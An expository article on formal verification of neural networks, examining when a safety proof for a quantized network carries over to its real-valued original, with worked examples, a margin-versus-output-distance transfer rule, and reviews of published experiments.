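# Transferring safety proofs from a quantized neural network to its real-valued counterpart

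## Why does a proof about a quantized network not settle the real-valued one?

Quantization compresses a neural network by replacing its real-number weights, and usually the intermediate values it computes, with integers of a few bits. The quantized network needs less memory and energy, and it can run on hardware that only does integer arithmetic. The practice is routine. TensorFlow Lite, a library for running networks on phones and other small devices, supports it, and Tesla's self-driving chip stores weights and data as 8-bit integers, as Zhang, Song and Sun point out in *QEBVerif* (2022).

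A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a particular network behaves acceptably on every input in a given set. Quantizing a network produces a new function with slightly different outputs, so a proof about the quantized network does not automatically hold for the real-valued one. The proof carries over if the two networks' outputs never differ by more than the proven property can tolerate, but this has to be shown separately.

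Most of the published evidence addresses the reverse problem. Researchers verified the original network and wanted to know whether the result also held for the quantized copy that would run in the car or phone. Their counts of how often the two networks disagree are still useful here, but the reader has to keep track of which network they verified.

### Networks, properties and verifiers

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases) and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. For hidden layer i,

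$$x^{(i)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{(i)}x^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)}\right),$$

and the output layer does the same without the ReLU. The real-valued network, f, is this function in exact arithmetic.

Safety properties for such networks usually have one shape, which Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, write as

$$x \in H \implies f(x) \in G.$$

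H is the input region and G is the safe set; the outputs outside G form the unsafe set. H is often a box containing every input whose coordinates are each within r of those of a chosen point, which means within distance r in the maximum norm (L∞). For a network that outputs a steering angle, G might be an interval of angles. An image classifier has one output per class and picks the class with the largest, so G contains the outputs in which the correct class has the largest value. The classifier is robust around an image if every input in the region H around that image produces an output in G. An input in H that produces an output outside G is an adversarial attack.

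Given a network and a property, a verifier returns a proof, a counterexample (an input in the region whose output is unsafe) or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never proves a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample.

Sena and colleagues sort the methods into three groups. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers take the network and the negation of the property as one logical formula and search for values that make it true. If there are none, the property holds. Optimisation methods, mainly mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), describe the network with linear constraints and some integer variables, such as a 0/1 variable for each ReLU that records whether its output is zero, and look for the worst output the constraints allow. Reachability methods push the whole input region through the network layer by layer. The exact set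 of outputs, the reachable set, quickly becomes too complicated to compute, so these methods enclose it in a larger, simpler shape. If that shape lies inside the safe set, so does every true output, as Debbas, Goubault and Putot explain in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026). If part of the shape lies outside, the network may be unsafe or the shape may be too loose, so the method returns "unknown".

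### Rounding a network to a few bits

The usual scheme for verification work is symmetric uniform quantization. A configuration ⟨τ, Q, F⟩ fixes how to store a number: τ gives the signedness (+ for unsigned, ± for signed), Q is the total number of bits, and F is the number of those bits that stand after the binary point. A real number u becomes the integer

$$\hat{u} = \mathrm{clamp}\left(\lfloor 2^{F} u \rceil,\; C^{lb},\; C^{ub}\right),$$

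where the half-brackets mean rounding to the nearest integer. Clamping replaces anything below the lower limit with the lower limit and anything above the upper limit with the upper limit. For unsigned numbers the limits are 0 and 2^Q − 1; for signed numbers they are −2^(Q−1) and 2^(Q−1) − 1. To read the integer as a real number again, divide by 2^F.

*QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of quantizing the weight 1.2345 with the configuration ⟨±, 4, 2⟩. Multiplying the weight by 2² gives 4.938, which rounds to 5. This is within the signed 4-bit range of −8 to 7, so clamping doesn't change it. The stored 5 represents 5/4 = 1.25, so the error is 0.0155.

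The representable numbers lie 0.25 apart in this configuration, so rounding moves a weight by at most 0.125. Clamping has no such limit; for example, a weight of 2.3 would be scaled to 9.2, rounded to 9, and then clamped to 7, which represents 1.75, an error of 0.55. The QVIP paper avoids this by assuming enough integer bits for every weight to fit.

The quantized network, q, applies this treatment to the inputs, weights and biases, and then again to every hidden value. Its hidden layers compute

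$$\hat{x}^{(i)} = \mathrm{clamp}\left(\lfloor 2^{F_i}\hat{W}^{(i)}\hat{x}^{(i-1)} + 2^{F_h-F_b}\hat{b}^{(i)} \rceil,\; 0,\; C_h^{ub}\right).$$

The subscripts h and b mark the configurations for hidden values and biases, and the powers of two only align the binary points before the addition. The lower limit of 0 acts as the ReLU. An ordinary ReLU network has no upper limit, so q cuts off large hidden values that f passes unchanged. Rounding also happens at every layer, so each layer adds a new error to those it receives.

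A two-input example from the same paper shows how small the effect can be. The real-valued network maps the input (0.616, 0.114) to hidden values (0.217, 1.051) and then to outputs (0.499, 0.640). With six bits per number, four of them fractional, the input becomes the integers (10, 2), the hidden values (3, 17) and the outputs (8, 10), which represent 0.5 and 0.625 after division by 16. Both networks put the input in the second class, but quantization shrinks the gap between the outputs from 0.141 to 0.125.

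Quantization applies to inputs as well as weights. A network with 8-bit inputs accepts only 256 values per coordinate. The finite set of possible inputs is called the input grid. A proof about q covers only the grid points in the region, but f also has outputs at the points between them.

### One set of weights, three kinds of arithmetic

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, distinguish a network from its interpretation, the arithmetic used to evaluate it, and describe three interpretations. In real arithmetic, every sum and product is exact. No computer runs this version, but most verifiers analyze it because ReLU networks over the real numbers suit linear programming. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, each operation rounds to a fixed number of significant digits. In fixed-point arithmetic, which quantized networks use, values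 round to a small, fixed number of digits after the point.

A safety property can hold for a network under one kind of arithmetic and fail under another, so a claim that the network is safe is incomplete without specifying the arithmetic. Verifiers of real-valued networks mostly assume that the floating-point version is close enough to the real-valued one. Jia and Rinard undermined this assumption in 2020 with attacks on the floating-point version of a verified network. Nobody can assume that a version quantized to 4 or 8 bits is close enough.

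The integer version is harder to verify in the worst case, even though it has only finitely many inputs. For real-valued ReLU networks and properties made of linear inequalities, verification is NP-complete. Henzinger and colleagues proved that for quantized networks, with properties in a logic of bit-vectors, it is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists generally believe is harder than NP-complete. Their construction uses neurons whose bit-width grows exponentially, unlike those on an 8-bit chip, so the theorem does not predict how long it takes to verify a practical network. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) classifies such problems by type of property and arithmetic, and also concludes that quantization does not make verification easier.

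### One input, opposite verdicts

Sena and colleagues give a network small enough to check on paper. It has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 3x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 4x_2).$$

The application requires an output of at least 2.7, and the input is (0.749, 0.498). In real arithmetic, the first neuron gives 1.498 − 1.494 = 0.004 and the second gives 0.749 + 1.992 = 2.741. The output is 2.745, which meets the requirement. Sena and colleagues report that with four integer bits and six fractional bits, the output is 2.6867, which fails the requirement.

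The weights here are small integers, which six fractional bits represent exactly, so all the error comes from the inputs. Rounding 0.749 and 0.498 down to multiples of 1/64 gives 47/64 and 31/64. The output is then 1/64 + 171/64 = 2.6875, which differs from the printed figure only in the last digits. Rounding to the nearest multiple instead gives 48/64 and 32/64, and an output of exactly 2.75, which comfortably satisfies the requirement. Whether the quantized network satisfies the requirement therefore depends on the rounding rule as well as the number of bits. Both papers by Zhang and colleagues round to the nearest integer, while others truncate.

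In this example the real-valued network f is safe and the quantized network q is not. The reverse case, which matters for a proof about q, needs only a small change. If the input stays the same, rounding is to nearest, and the required minimum rises from 2.7 to 2.747, then q passes with 2.75 and f fails with 2.745. The margin by which q passes, 0.003, is smaller than the 0.005 difference between the two outputs, so a property correctly proved for q is false for f.

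A result about the quantized network q can mislead someone about the real-valued network f in three ways. In a false proof, q has the property but f does not. In a false alarm, q violates the property but f satisfies it. The mildest case is an invalid counterexample, where both networks violate the property but the input that the verifier found for q does not cause a violation in f. A false proof is the worst for safety, since the other two only waste time.

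### More bits, but not steadily better agreement

Using more bits is a less reliable remedy than one would think. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) shows why with a toy network of one input, four hidden neurons and two outputs. One of the outputs does not depend on the input. The network computes it by starting from 1/2, multiplying by 3/2, subtracting the result from 1, and multiplying by 3/2 again, truncating to the available fractional bits after each step.

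- In real arithmetic the values are 3/4, 1/4 and 3/8. Three fractional bits are enough to hold all of them exactly.
- With two fractional bits the last value, 3/8, does not fit and truncates to 1/4.
- With one fractional bit, 3/4 truncates to 1/2 straight away. Subtracting from 1 gives 1/2, multiplying gives 3/4, and that truncates to 1/2 again.

Measured in eighths, this output is 3 in the real-valued network, 2 with two fractional bits and 4 with one. Suppose the other output, which belongs to the correct class, varies with the input between 2.5 and 6.5 on the same scale. It always exceeds 2, so the two-bit network is robust, and a verifier would rightly prove it. But it does not always exceed 3, so the real-valued network admits an attack, and the two-bit result is a false proof. The one-bit network also admits an attack, because the varying output can fall below 4, so the coarser quantization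 gives the right verdict about the real-valued network and the finer one gives the wrong verdict. Even then, a counterexample for the one-bit network may not be one for the real-valued network. For example, an input that puts the varying output at 3.5 is an attack on the one-bit network but harmless in the real-valued one.

If the varying output instead lies between 0.5 and 2.5, and the constant output belongs to the correct class, the disagreement reverses. Only the two-bit network can be attacked, so anyone who used it to judge f would raise a false alarm.

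This can happen with rounding to nearest as well as with truncation. With ties rounded up, 5/16 becomes 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three, so the rounded value is above the true value, then below it, then above it again. Each extra bit halves the maximum rounding error, but a verdict near the boundary of the safe set depends on the actual signed error after errors from several neurons have added up or cancelled. That error need not shrink steadily as bits are added.

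Giacobbe and colleagues then measured how often this happens in a more realistic network. They trained a classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs (890 neurons in all). Both the real-valued and quantized versions used a ReLU capped at 7. They quantized the network to between 6 and 10 bits without retraining it, and kept the inputs at 8 bits throughout. For the first 200 test images, they asked whether changing each pixel by at most 1 could change the class. For the next 100, they allowed a change of up to 2. They checked f with Reluplex, a complete verifier for ReLU networks over the real numbers. They checked each quantized version with an SMT solver that followed the integer arithmetic bit by bit, and its median time per image rose from 18 minutes at 6 bits to almost 9 hours at 10. At least one method ran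 out of time on 56 of the 300 images, which left 244.

| Bits | Both robust | Only the quantized network robust | Only the real-valued network robust | Neither robust | Attacks on the real-valued network that fail on the quantized one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 66.4% | 3.3% | 25.0% | 5.3% | 8% |
| 7 | 84.8% | 1.6% | 6.6% | 7.0% | 6% |
| 8 | 88.5% | 0.4% | 2.9% | 8.2% | 10% |
| 9 | 91.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8.2% | 20% |
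| 10 | 91.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8.2% | 20% |

Giacobbe and colleagues verified the real-valued network and asked how well the result carried over to the quantized one. In that direction, a proof fails to transfer when only the real-valued network is robust, which happened on a quarter of all images at 6 bits. Much of that is probably due to the accuracy lost in quantization. On the same 244 images, the 6-bit network classified only 73.4% correctly, against 94.7% for the original, so it misclassifies many of them even without perturbation.

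A proof that q is robust on an image is false for f if only q is robust there. This happened on 8 of the 244 images (3.3%) at 6 bits, 4 at 7 bits, and 1 (0.4%) from 8 bits on. These shares are small partly because a transferred proof can only be false where f admits an attack, and f admitted one on just 21 images. Proofs transferred from the 6-bit network would have wrongly shown f to be robust on 8 of those 21, more than a third. Adding bits reduced the number of false proofs but did not eliminate them at any precision tested.

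The figures for invalid counterexamples rise with the number of bits, which looks strange next to the other columns. But each is based on only 13 to 20 images, and they are consistent with one failed attack at 6 bits and four at 10, so the evidence for a trend is weak. They also cover attacks found on f and tried on q, and the experiment gives no figure for attacks found on q and tried on f.

The verdict on individual images can also change while the averages stay steady. Giacobbe and colleagues found images on which the 7-bit network is robust and the 9-bit and 10-bit networks are not. The 56 images that dropped out may well be the ones most sensitive to rounding. In the QVIP experiments, which used a different solver, the tasks that timed out clustered around perturbation sizes close to the limit of a network's robustness, where a small rounding error is most likely to change the verdict.

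The same paper reports a second experiment, on a numerical property. A network predicted students' mathematics scores (0 to 100) from personal data, and the property was the largest difference in prediction between any two students who differ only in gender. The average prediction error hardly changed with quantization, staying between 4.1 and 4.6 points from 6 to 10 bits, but the largest gender gap grew from 15 points at 10 bits to 22 at 6. A proof that the gap never exceeds 15 points would be correct for the 10-bit network but wrong by about 7 points for the 6-bit one, and the test error would not have revealed the difference.

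### Why 99% agreement is not a proof

In September 2020, Duncan, Komendantskaya and colleagues reported a more reassuring result in *Relative Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*. They found that quantized networks were robust on 98.6% to 99.7% of the images on which the full-precision originals were robust. The two classifiers they tested had two hidden layers each, with 512 neurons per layer for MNIST and 256 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They quantized both to 8 bits with TensorFlow Lite, without retraining.

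For each correctly classified image, a tool named DLV generated altered copies, each with some pixels changed in steps of a set size, up to a set total. If the full-precision network classified every copy correctly, DLV certified it as robust around that image. Duncan and colleagues then ran the quantized network on the same copies and counted it as robust relative to the original network if it also classified them all correctly. With the largest pixel changes on MNIST, the quantized network passed on 646 of 648 images in one setting and 2,312 of 2,323 in another. In the worst MNIST setting, it failed on 43 of 3,282.

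DLV verified the full-precision network, but the quantized one was only tested. DLV's argument that the input copies cover the whole region applies only to the full-precision network, so an 8-bit network that passes on all of them could still have an attack elsewhere in the region. The figures are therefore an upper bound on how often robustness survived, and they measure transfer from the full-precision network to the quantized one.

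Even if the 99% figure is accurate, it does not establish a safety property, because a safety property covers every input in the region and one bad input makes it false. Duncan and colleagues mention that whenever the quantized network failed, it misclassified exactly one of the altered copies. A tester who left that copy out would have recorded perfect agreement. An average over images also doesn't show whether the particular image or flight condition that somebody has a proof about falls in the 99% or the 1%.

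The less prominent half of their study bears more directly on proofs about q. They collected images for which DLV had found an attack on the full-precision network and tried the same attack on the quantized one. Crude changes to MNIST digits nearly always fooled both networks (98.9% in one setting), but subtle changes often fooled only the full-precision one. With the finest changes to CIFAR-10 images, DLV found attacks on the full-precision network for 219 images, and only 114 of these attacks also changed the 8-bit network's answer. On the other 105, the quantized network correctly classified an input that the original gets wrong. Duncan and colleagues count this in favour of quantization, since low precision seems to filter out fine noise. But for somebody who examines q to learn about f, the same filtering hides attacks that work on f. Nor does the result show that q was robust around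 those 105 images, because other attacks may exist.

Both studies date from 2020 and used small networks. Among newer measurements, the QVIP paper comes closest. It verified MNIST classifiers at 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits and found that accuracy stayed between 96.8% and 97.6%, while robustness improved overall as the bits increased. For one architecture, the average perturbation that the network could withstand was 5 at 4 bits and 9 at 6 bits, counting only the images that the solver finished. The apparent conflict with the finding about bits is probably due to the training. The QVIP networks came from quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding while the weights are still adjusting, so the versions at different bit-widths have different weights and are not roundings of one original. The paper did not compare any of them with a real-valued network, though it states that robustness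 need not transfer in either direction.

Later work on larger systems also finds that the original and quantized networks usually agree, with occasional bad cases. In *ProCerDCL* (2026), simulated 8-bit quantization changed the predicted class of 2 out of 400 unperturbed inputs. *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization* (2025) describes an image classifier whose accuracy fell to 63.7% under one policy for assigning precision to its layers. Two other versions of the classifier kept about 87.7% under the same policy, and the first kept 87.1% under another. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports that safeguards and bias can get worse in a quantized language model while truthfulness stays more stable. All three papers report measurements on samples, and none determines, region by region, whether the original and quantized networks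 both have a property, which Giacobbe and colleagues did for their 244 digits.

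## When does the proof carry over?

Whether a proof about q carries over to f depends on two numbers, and the first has to be smaller than the second. The output distance, d, is the greatest difference between the two networks' outputs when both receive the same input from the input region H:

$$d = \sup_{x \in H} \lVert f(x) - q(x) \rVert.$$

The output margin, m, is the least distance from any output of q to any point of the unsafe set U:

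$$m = \inf_{x \in H,\; u \in U} \lVert q(x) - u \rVert.$$

"Sup" means the greatest value, or the limit the values approach if there is no greatest one. "Inf" means the least value, or the limit the values approach if there is no least one. The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of the size of a list of numbers.

*Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* (Cooke, Mo and Xiang, 2023) defines d in this way for a network and its quantized version. Its example is a random network with one input, three hidden layers of 50 neurons and one output. Cutting the weights and biases to four decimal places gave d = 0.5008 for inputs between 0 and 1. For a proof, d has to be compared with the property's margin, although the paper compares it with the range of the outputs and calls it very small. A property that q satisfies with a margin of 0.6 also holds for f,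 but one with a margin of 0.4 may not.

### The rule and its proof

If d < m, then f satisfies the property that the verifier proved for q.

To prove this, take any input x in the region and any unsafe output u. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance from q(x) to u is no longer than the detour through f(x):

$$\lVert q(x) - u \rVert \le \lVert q(x) - f(x) \rVert + \lVert f(x) - u \rVert.$$

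The left side is at least m, and the first term on the right is at most d. Therefore

$$\lVert f(x) - u \rVert \ge m - d > 0,$$

so f(x) is not u. Since x and u were arbitrary, no output of f is unsafe. The argument also shows that f has a margin of at least m − d of its own. Nothing in it depends on quantization, so it holds for any two networks with the same inputs and outputs. This is why results about pruned or otherwise reduced networks are relevant here.

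The exact values of d and m are usually unknown, but an upper bound D on d and a lower bound M on m are enough if D < M, because then d ≤ D < M ≤ m. Bounds in the opposite directions can't show that d < m. For example, the largest difference found on a million sample inputs is only a lower bound on d.

### A worked example

Consider a network with one input between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = 0.7\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

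Both ReLUs have non-negative inputs on this region, so f(x) = 0.4 + 0.3x. Suppose q's weights are rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.25. To keep the arithmetic short, we leave inputs and hidden values unrounded. Then 0.7 becomes 0.75 and 0.4 becomes 0.5, while the weights and bias inside the ReLUs are 1 or −1 and stay the same, so q(x) = 0.5 + 0.25x.

The outputs of f run from 0.4 to 0.7 and those of q from 0.5 to 0.75. The difference f(x) − q(x) is −0.1 + 0.05x. Its size is greatest at x = 0, so d = 0.1. Now take three properties that a verifier could correctly prove for q:

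- **Output at most 0.9.** The highest output of q is 0.75, so m = 0.15. This exceeds d, and the property transfers to f.
- **Output at most 0.8.** Here m = 0.05, which is less than d, so the rule doesn't apply. But f never exceeds 0.7 and satisfies the property anyway.
- **Output at least 0.45.** The lowest output of q is 0.5, so m is again 0.05. This time the property is false for f, because f(0) = 0.4.

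"At most 0.8" and "at least 0.45" have the same d and m, but f satisfies the first and violates the second. A rule that uses only d and m would transfer both or neither, so no sound rule of that kind could have transferred "at most 0.8". Transferring it requires some information about where the two networks differ, or in which direction.

### Enlarging the reachable set

A reachability tool returns a set of outputs, so it is often easier to apply the rule to sets. Write R_f and R_q for the reachable sets of the two networks. Every output of f lies within d of some output of q, which means that

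$$R_f \subseteq R_q \oplus B(0, d).$$

B(0, d) is the ball of radius d around the origin, and ⊕ is the Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one set to every point of the other. If the enlarged set contains no unsafe output, f is safe. In the example, the enlarged set is the interval from 0.4 to 0.85, which satisfies "at most 0.9" but neither of the other two properties. A simpler shape that encloses R_q also works, but makes the check somewhat less precise.

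An equivalent check leaves R_q unchanged and enlarges the unsafe set by d. Xiang and Shao (2022) did this for reduced networks in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*. They verified a small network against an enlarged unsafe set and transferred the result to the large original.

A year later, Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, stated the first version, again with a reduced network in place of q. But their formula and algorithm both enlarge the set by only half the output distance d. The radius has to be the whole of d, because they define d as the greatest difference between the two outputs. In the example above, half of d is 0.05, so the enlarged interval would run from 0.45 to 0.8. It would miss f(0) = 0.4 and seem to prove the false claim that the output of f is at least 0.45.

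### When d equals m

If d and m are equal, the proof carries over when the unsafe set is open (contains none of its boundary points), but may not when it is closed (contains all of them). Suppose q always outputs 0.8 and f always outputs 0.9. The property "at most 0.9" has an open unsafe set, the values above 0.9. The property "below 0.9" has a closed unsafe set, which also includes 0.9. For both properties d = m = 0.1, but f satisfies "at most 0.9" and violates "below 0.9".

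If the unsafe set is open and q is safe, d = m is always enough. Suppose f(x) were unsafe. It would lie within m of q(x), and because the set is open, some point slightly closer to q(x) would also be unsafe. That point would be less than m from q(x), which contradicts the definition of m. If the unsafe set is closed, d must be strictly less than m. A tool that rounds in its own calculations should require d < m in both cases.

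### Same norm, same region, same scale

The comparison is only valid if d and m use the same norm. Suppose q and f each have two outputs, and a pair of outputs is unsafe if its sum is 0.17 or more. For some input, q outputs (0, 0) and f outputs (0.1, 0.1), which is unsafe. In the maximum norm, these two points are 0.1 apart, and the nearest unsafe point to q's output is 0.085 away. In the Euclidean norm, the distances are about 0.141 and 0.120. The first distance is larger in both norms, so the proof correctly fails to carry over. But someone who took d = 0.1 from one tool and m = 0.120 from another would wrongly conclude that it does.

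The two numbers also have to cover the same inputs, because the conclusion holds only where their input regions overlap. For example, the error bound that Zhang and colleagues define in the QEBVerif paper covers only points on the quantized input grid, so by itself it gives no information about f between those points.

Finally, the outputs need a common scale before they can be subtracted, so q's integers have to be converted back to real numbers. Debbas and colleagues describe a more general scheme than scaling by a power of two, with a scale factor s and an offset z. An integer n represents approximately s(n − z), if clamping didn't change it.

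### True properties that the rule misses

The rule is sufficient but not necessary. It compares the largest difference in the region with the smallest margin, as if both occurred at the same input and the difference pointed directly toward the unsafe set. Neither is true for "at most 0.8". The largest difference occurs at x = 0, where q is 0.3 below the limit, while the smallest margin occurs at x = 1, where the networks differ by only 0.05. Also, f lies below q throughout the region, so the difference points away from the unsafe outputs.

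**Keeping the sign.** In the example, f − q lies between −0.1 and −0.05 for every input. So f can't exceed 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.7, and "at most 0.8" transfers after all. The same bounds show only that f is at least 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which correctly leaves "at least 0.45" unproved. With several outputs, the set of possible differences, or a box around it, replaces the ball added to R_q. This often requires no extra computation, because Zhang and colleagues' method already computes an interval for the difference before comparing it with an error bound.

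If the difference between q and f has the same sign everywhere, some properties transfer without any margin. For example, if f is always below q, every upper limit proved for q also holds for f. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) uses a one-sided guarantee of this kind. The method builds a smaller network so that a property proved for it must also hold for the original. If the smaller network is too coarse, the verifier may return a counterexample that doesn't apply to the original, in which case the method refines the smaller network and tries again. Ordinary quantization doesn't give this guarantee, because rounding to the nearest value raises some weights and lowers others.

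**Comparing input by input.** The triangle inequality works at each input separately, so it is enough that

$$\lVert f(x) - q(x) \rVert < \inf_{u \in U} \lVert q(x) - u \rVert \quad \text{for every } x \in H.$$

For "at most 0.8", the left side is 0.1 − 0.05x and the right side is 0.3 − 0.25x. The left side is smaller for every x below 1, and both sides equal 0.05 at x = 1. Equality is enough there because the unsafe set is open, so the property transfers without using the sign. For "at least 0.45", the right side is instead 0.05 + 0.25x. The comparison fails for x below 1/6, which are exactly the inputs where f violates the property.

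**Splitting the region.** One can also divide H into pieces and compare d with m on each piece. Take "at most 0.82". On the whole region m = 0.07 and d = 0.1, so the rule does not apply. Now cut the region at x = 0.75:

- From 0 to 0.75, the highest output of q is 0.6875, so m = 0.1325 against d = 0.1.
- From 0.75 to 1, m is still 0.07, but d falls to 0.0625.

Both pieces pass, so the property holds for f on the whole region. Splitting cannot make the proof of "at most 0.8" carry over, because any piece that ends at x = 1, however narrow, has m = 0.05 and d slightly above 0.05. Finitely many cuts suffice if both networks are continuous, the input-by-input comparison has some slack everywhere, and the bounds tighten as the pieces shrink. A network that rounds its hidden values isn't continuous, so the cuts may also have to follow its jumps.

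Zhang and colleagues report that Paulsen and colleagues had already refined the input region to prove bounds on the difference between two networks. But the number of pieces can become unmanageable. Even halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image would produce 2^784 of them. Refinement of any kind also has a limit. Adding the exact signed difference to q(x) at every input gives f(x), so the most precise comparison possible is a direct verification of f.

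### How often the rule misses in practice

Xiang and Shao's 2022 experiment shows how often a safety proof carried over, though it used reduced networks instead of quantized ones. They tested 27 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The originals had six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the reduced versions had two hidden layers of 10. Analysis of the reduced networks proved one standard safety property for 18 of the originals and gave an "uncertain" result for the other nine. Direct verification found that six of those nine were safe and three were unsafe. The rule therefore proved safety for 18 of the 24 safe networks and, as it should, for none of the unsafe ones.

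Xiang and Shao attribute the uncertain results mainly to the size of their bounds on the output distance. Their figures support this for the six safe networks with uncertain results, which have the six largest bounds of the 27, from 0.037 to 0.184. No proof transferred with a bound above 0.0254. But the three unsafe networks had bounds below 0.007, and no tighter bound could have proved them safe.

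Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020) show in *DeepAbstract* that a transfer can stop working abruptly. They merged neurons that behave alike in an MNIST classifier with six hidden layers of 300 neurons, verified the reduced network, and widened the resulting bounds to cover the original. The verifier they used, DeepPoly, could directly prove the original network robust on 197 of 200 images.

| Neurons removed | Proofs transferred to the original |
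|---|---|
| 14.7% | 195 |
| 15.3% | 190 |
| 18.1% | 63 |
| 19.4% | 0 |

At the last setting, the reduced network was as easy to verify as before, and DeepPoly proved it robust on 196 images. None of those proofs carried over to the original network, because the allowance for the difference between the two networks had become too large.

Another problem with these transfers is that Ashok and colleagues measure how much merged neurons differ on a finite set of inputs, while robustness concerns every input near an image. For instance, neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x − 1) agree at x = 1 but differ by 0.1 at x = 0.9. The measure combines the differences over the whole sample, so it probably overestimates the difference at most individual inputs, but it doesn't give the guaranteed upper bound over the region that the rule requires.

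### Proofs that run from f to q

When f is the verified network and the result is transferred to q, the same rule applies, but the margin is the smallest distance from any output of f to the unsafe set. The output distance d does not change, because the distance between f(x) and q(x) is symmetric, but signed bounds change sign.

The two margins can differ by as much as d, so a property may transfer in one direction only. In the worked example, with d = 0.1:

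| Property | Margin of q | Margin of f | Transfers from q to f | Transfers from f to q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| At most 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.10 | No | Yes (equality, open unsafe set) |
| At least 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Yes | No |
| At least 0.45 | 0.05 | None (f violates it) | No | Nothing to transfer |

A published value of d can therefore be used in either direction, whatever its original purpose. Cooke and colleagues, for instance, drew a band of ±0.5008 around the output of f to show where q could lie. The same band around q shows where f could lie. A published margin is less flexible because it applies only to the verified network.

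Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, applies the idea to a classifier, with the real-valued network as the verified one and its floating-point version as the one that inherits the result. The usual check in real arithmetic takes the gap between the winning output and each other output at the given input. It then compares the gap with Lε, where ε is the size of the allowed perturbation and L is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the gap can change as the input moves. Murray requires an additional allowance for the difference between the two versions, at every input within ε and not just at the original one. (For a classifier, two outputs can move towards each other, so the gap may shrink by up to twice d.)

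L usually overestimates how fast the gap changes, and for three normally trained image classifiers this slack made the allowance almost unnecessary. At the standard perturbation sizes, Murray's search found no certified test image with a misclassified neighbour. False certificates appeared only at perturbations of about 0.000002 or less.

Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect at the output. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and L stays the same. In floating-point arithmetic, the large numbers magnify the rounding errors about a million times. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the real-arithmetic check still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search found an image within the permitted distance that the floating-point network classified differently.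 Similar changes to two other networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates. The search can miss cases, so the true numbers may be higher. The altered networks are artificial, but they show that neither a cautious estimate of the margin nor good test accuracy can replace a bound on d.

### Has anyone verified the quantized network first?

Little or no published work seems to prove a property of a quantized network and then transfer it to the real-valued original. The closest examples are the experiments by Xiang and Shao and by Ashok and colleagues, which transfer proofs from a simplified network to the original, but the simplified network has fewer neurons rather than fewer bits. Cooke and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues compare f with a quantized q, but to find out what quantization does to f. Research on verifying quantized networks mostly doesn't consider f. For example, *The Complexity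 of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* treats the safety of the quantized network as independent of its relation to the original.

The triangle inequality works equally well in both directions, so the mathematics doesn't prevent transferring a proof from q to f. Lack of demand is a more likely obstacle. The quantized network is usually the one that runs on the device, so engineers want a proof about q and have less use for one about f. It is also not obvious that q is easier to verify first, given the worst-case hardness result of Henzinger and colleagues.

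Anyone who attempts it needs two proofs, one for the margin of q and one for the bound on d. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a two-part format for reduced networks, which combines a proof that the reduced network has the property with a separate proof that the result transfers to the original. Different tools can produce the two parts, provided the reduction method has its own proof rule.

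## How large a perturbation does the proven property tolerate?

When a verifier reports that q is safe, it has shown that no output of q lies in the unsafe set, but not how close the nearest output comes. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas) gives a small fixed-point network whose lowest output is 2.0625. A verifier would report that both "the output is at least 2.0625" and "the output is at least 1" hold, although the margins are 0 and 1.0625. Finding m, or checking whether it exceeds a known bound on d, requires a slightly different query.

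### The margin for one linear constraint

Suppose an output y is safe if a·y ≤ b. Here a is a list of coefficients, a·y multiplies each output by its coefficient and adds the results, and b is the limit. The slack, b − a·y, is how far y stays below the limit. An error e in the output uses up a·e of the slack. The most that an error of size 1 can use up is called the dual norm of a:

$$\lVert a \rVert_* = \max_{\lVert e \rVert \le 1} a \cdot e.$$

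An error of size ε uses up at most ε times the dual norm, and an error in the worst direction uses up exactly that much. So the distance from y to the unsafe set is the slack divided by the dual norm. The input with the least slack determines the margin:

$$m = \frac{b - \max_{x \in H} a \cdot q(x)}{\lVert a \rVert_*}.$$

For errors in the maximum norm, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, because the worst error pushes every output in the harmful direction at once. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. In the earlier example with an unsafe sum of 0.17, the coefficients are (1, 1), so the distance is 0.17/2 = 0.085 in the maximum norm and 0.17/√2 ≈ 0.120 in the Euclidean norm.

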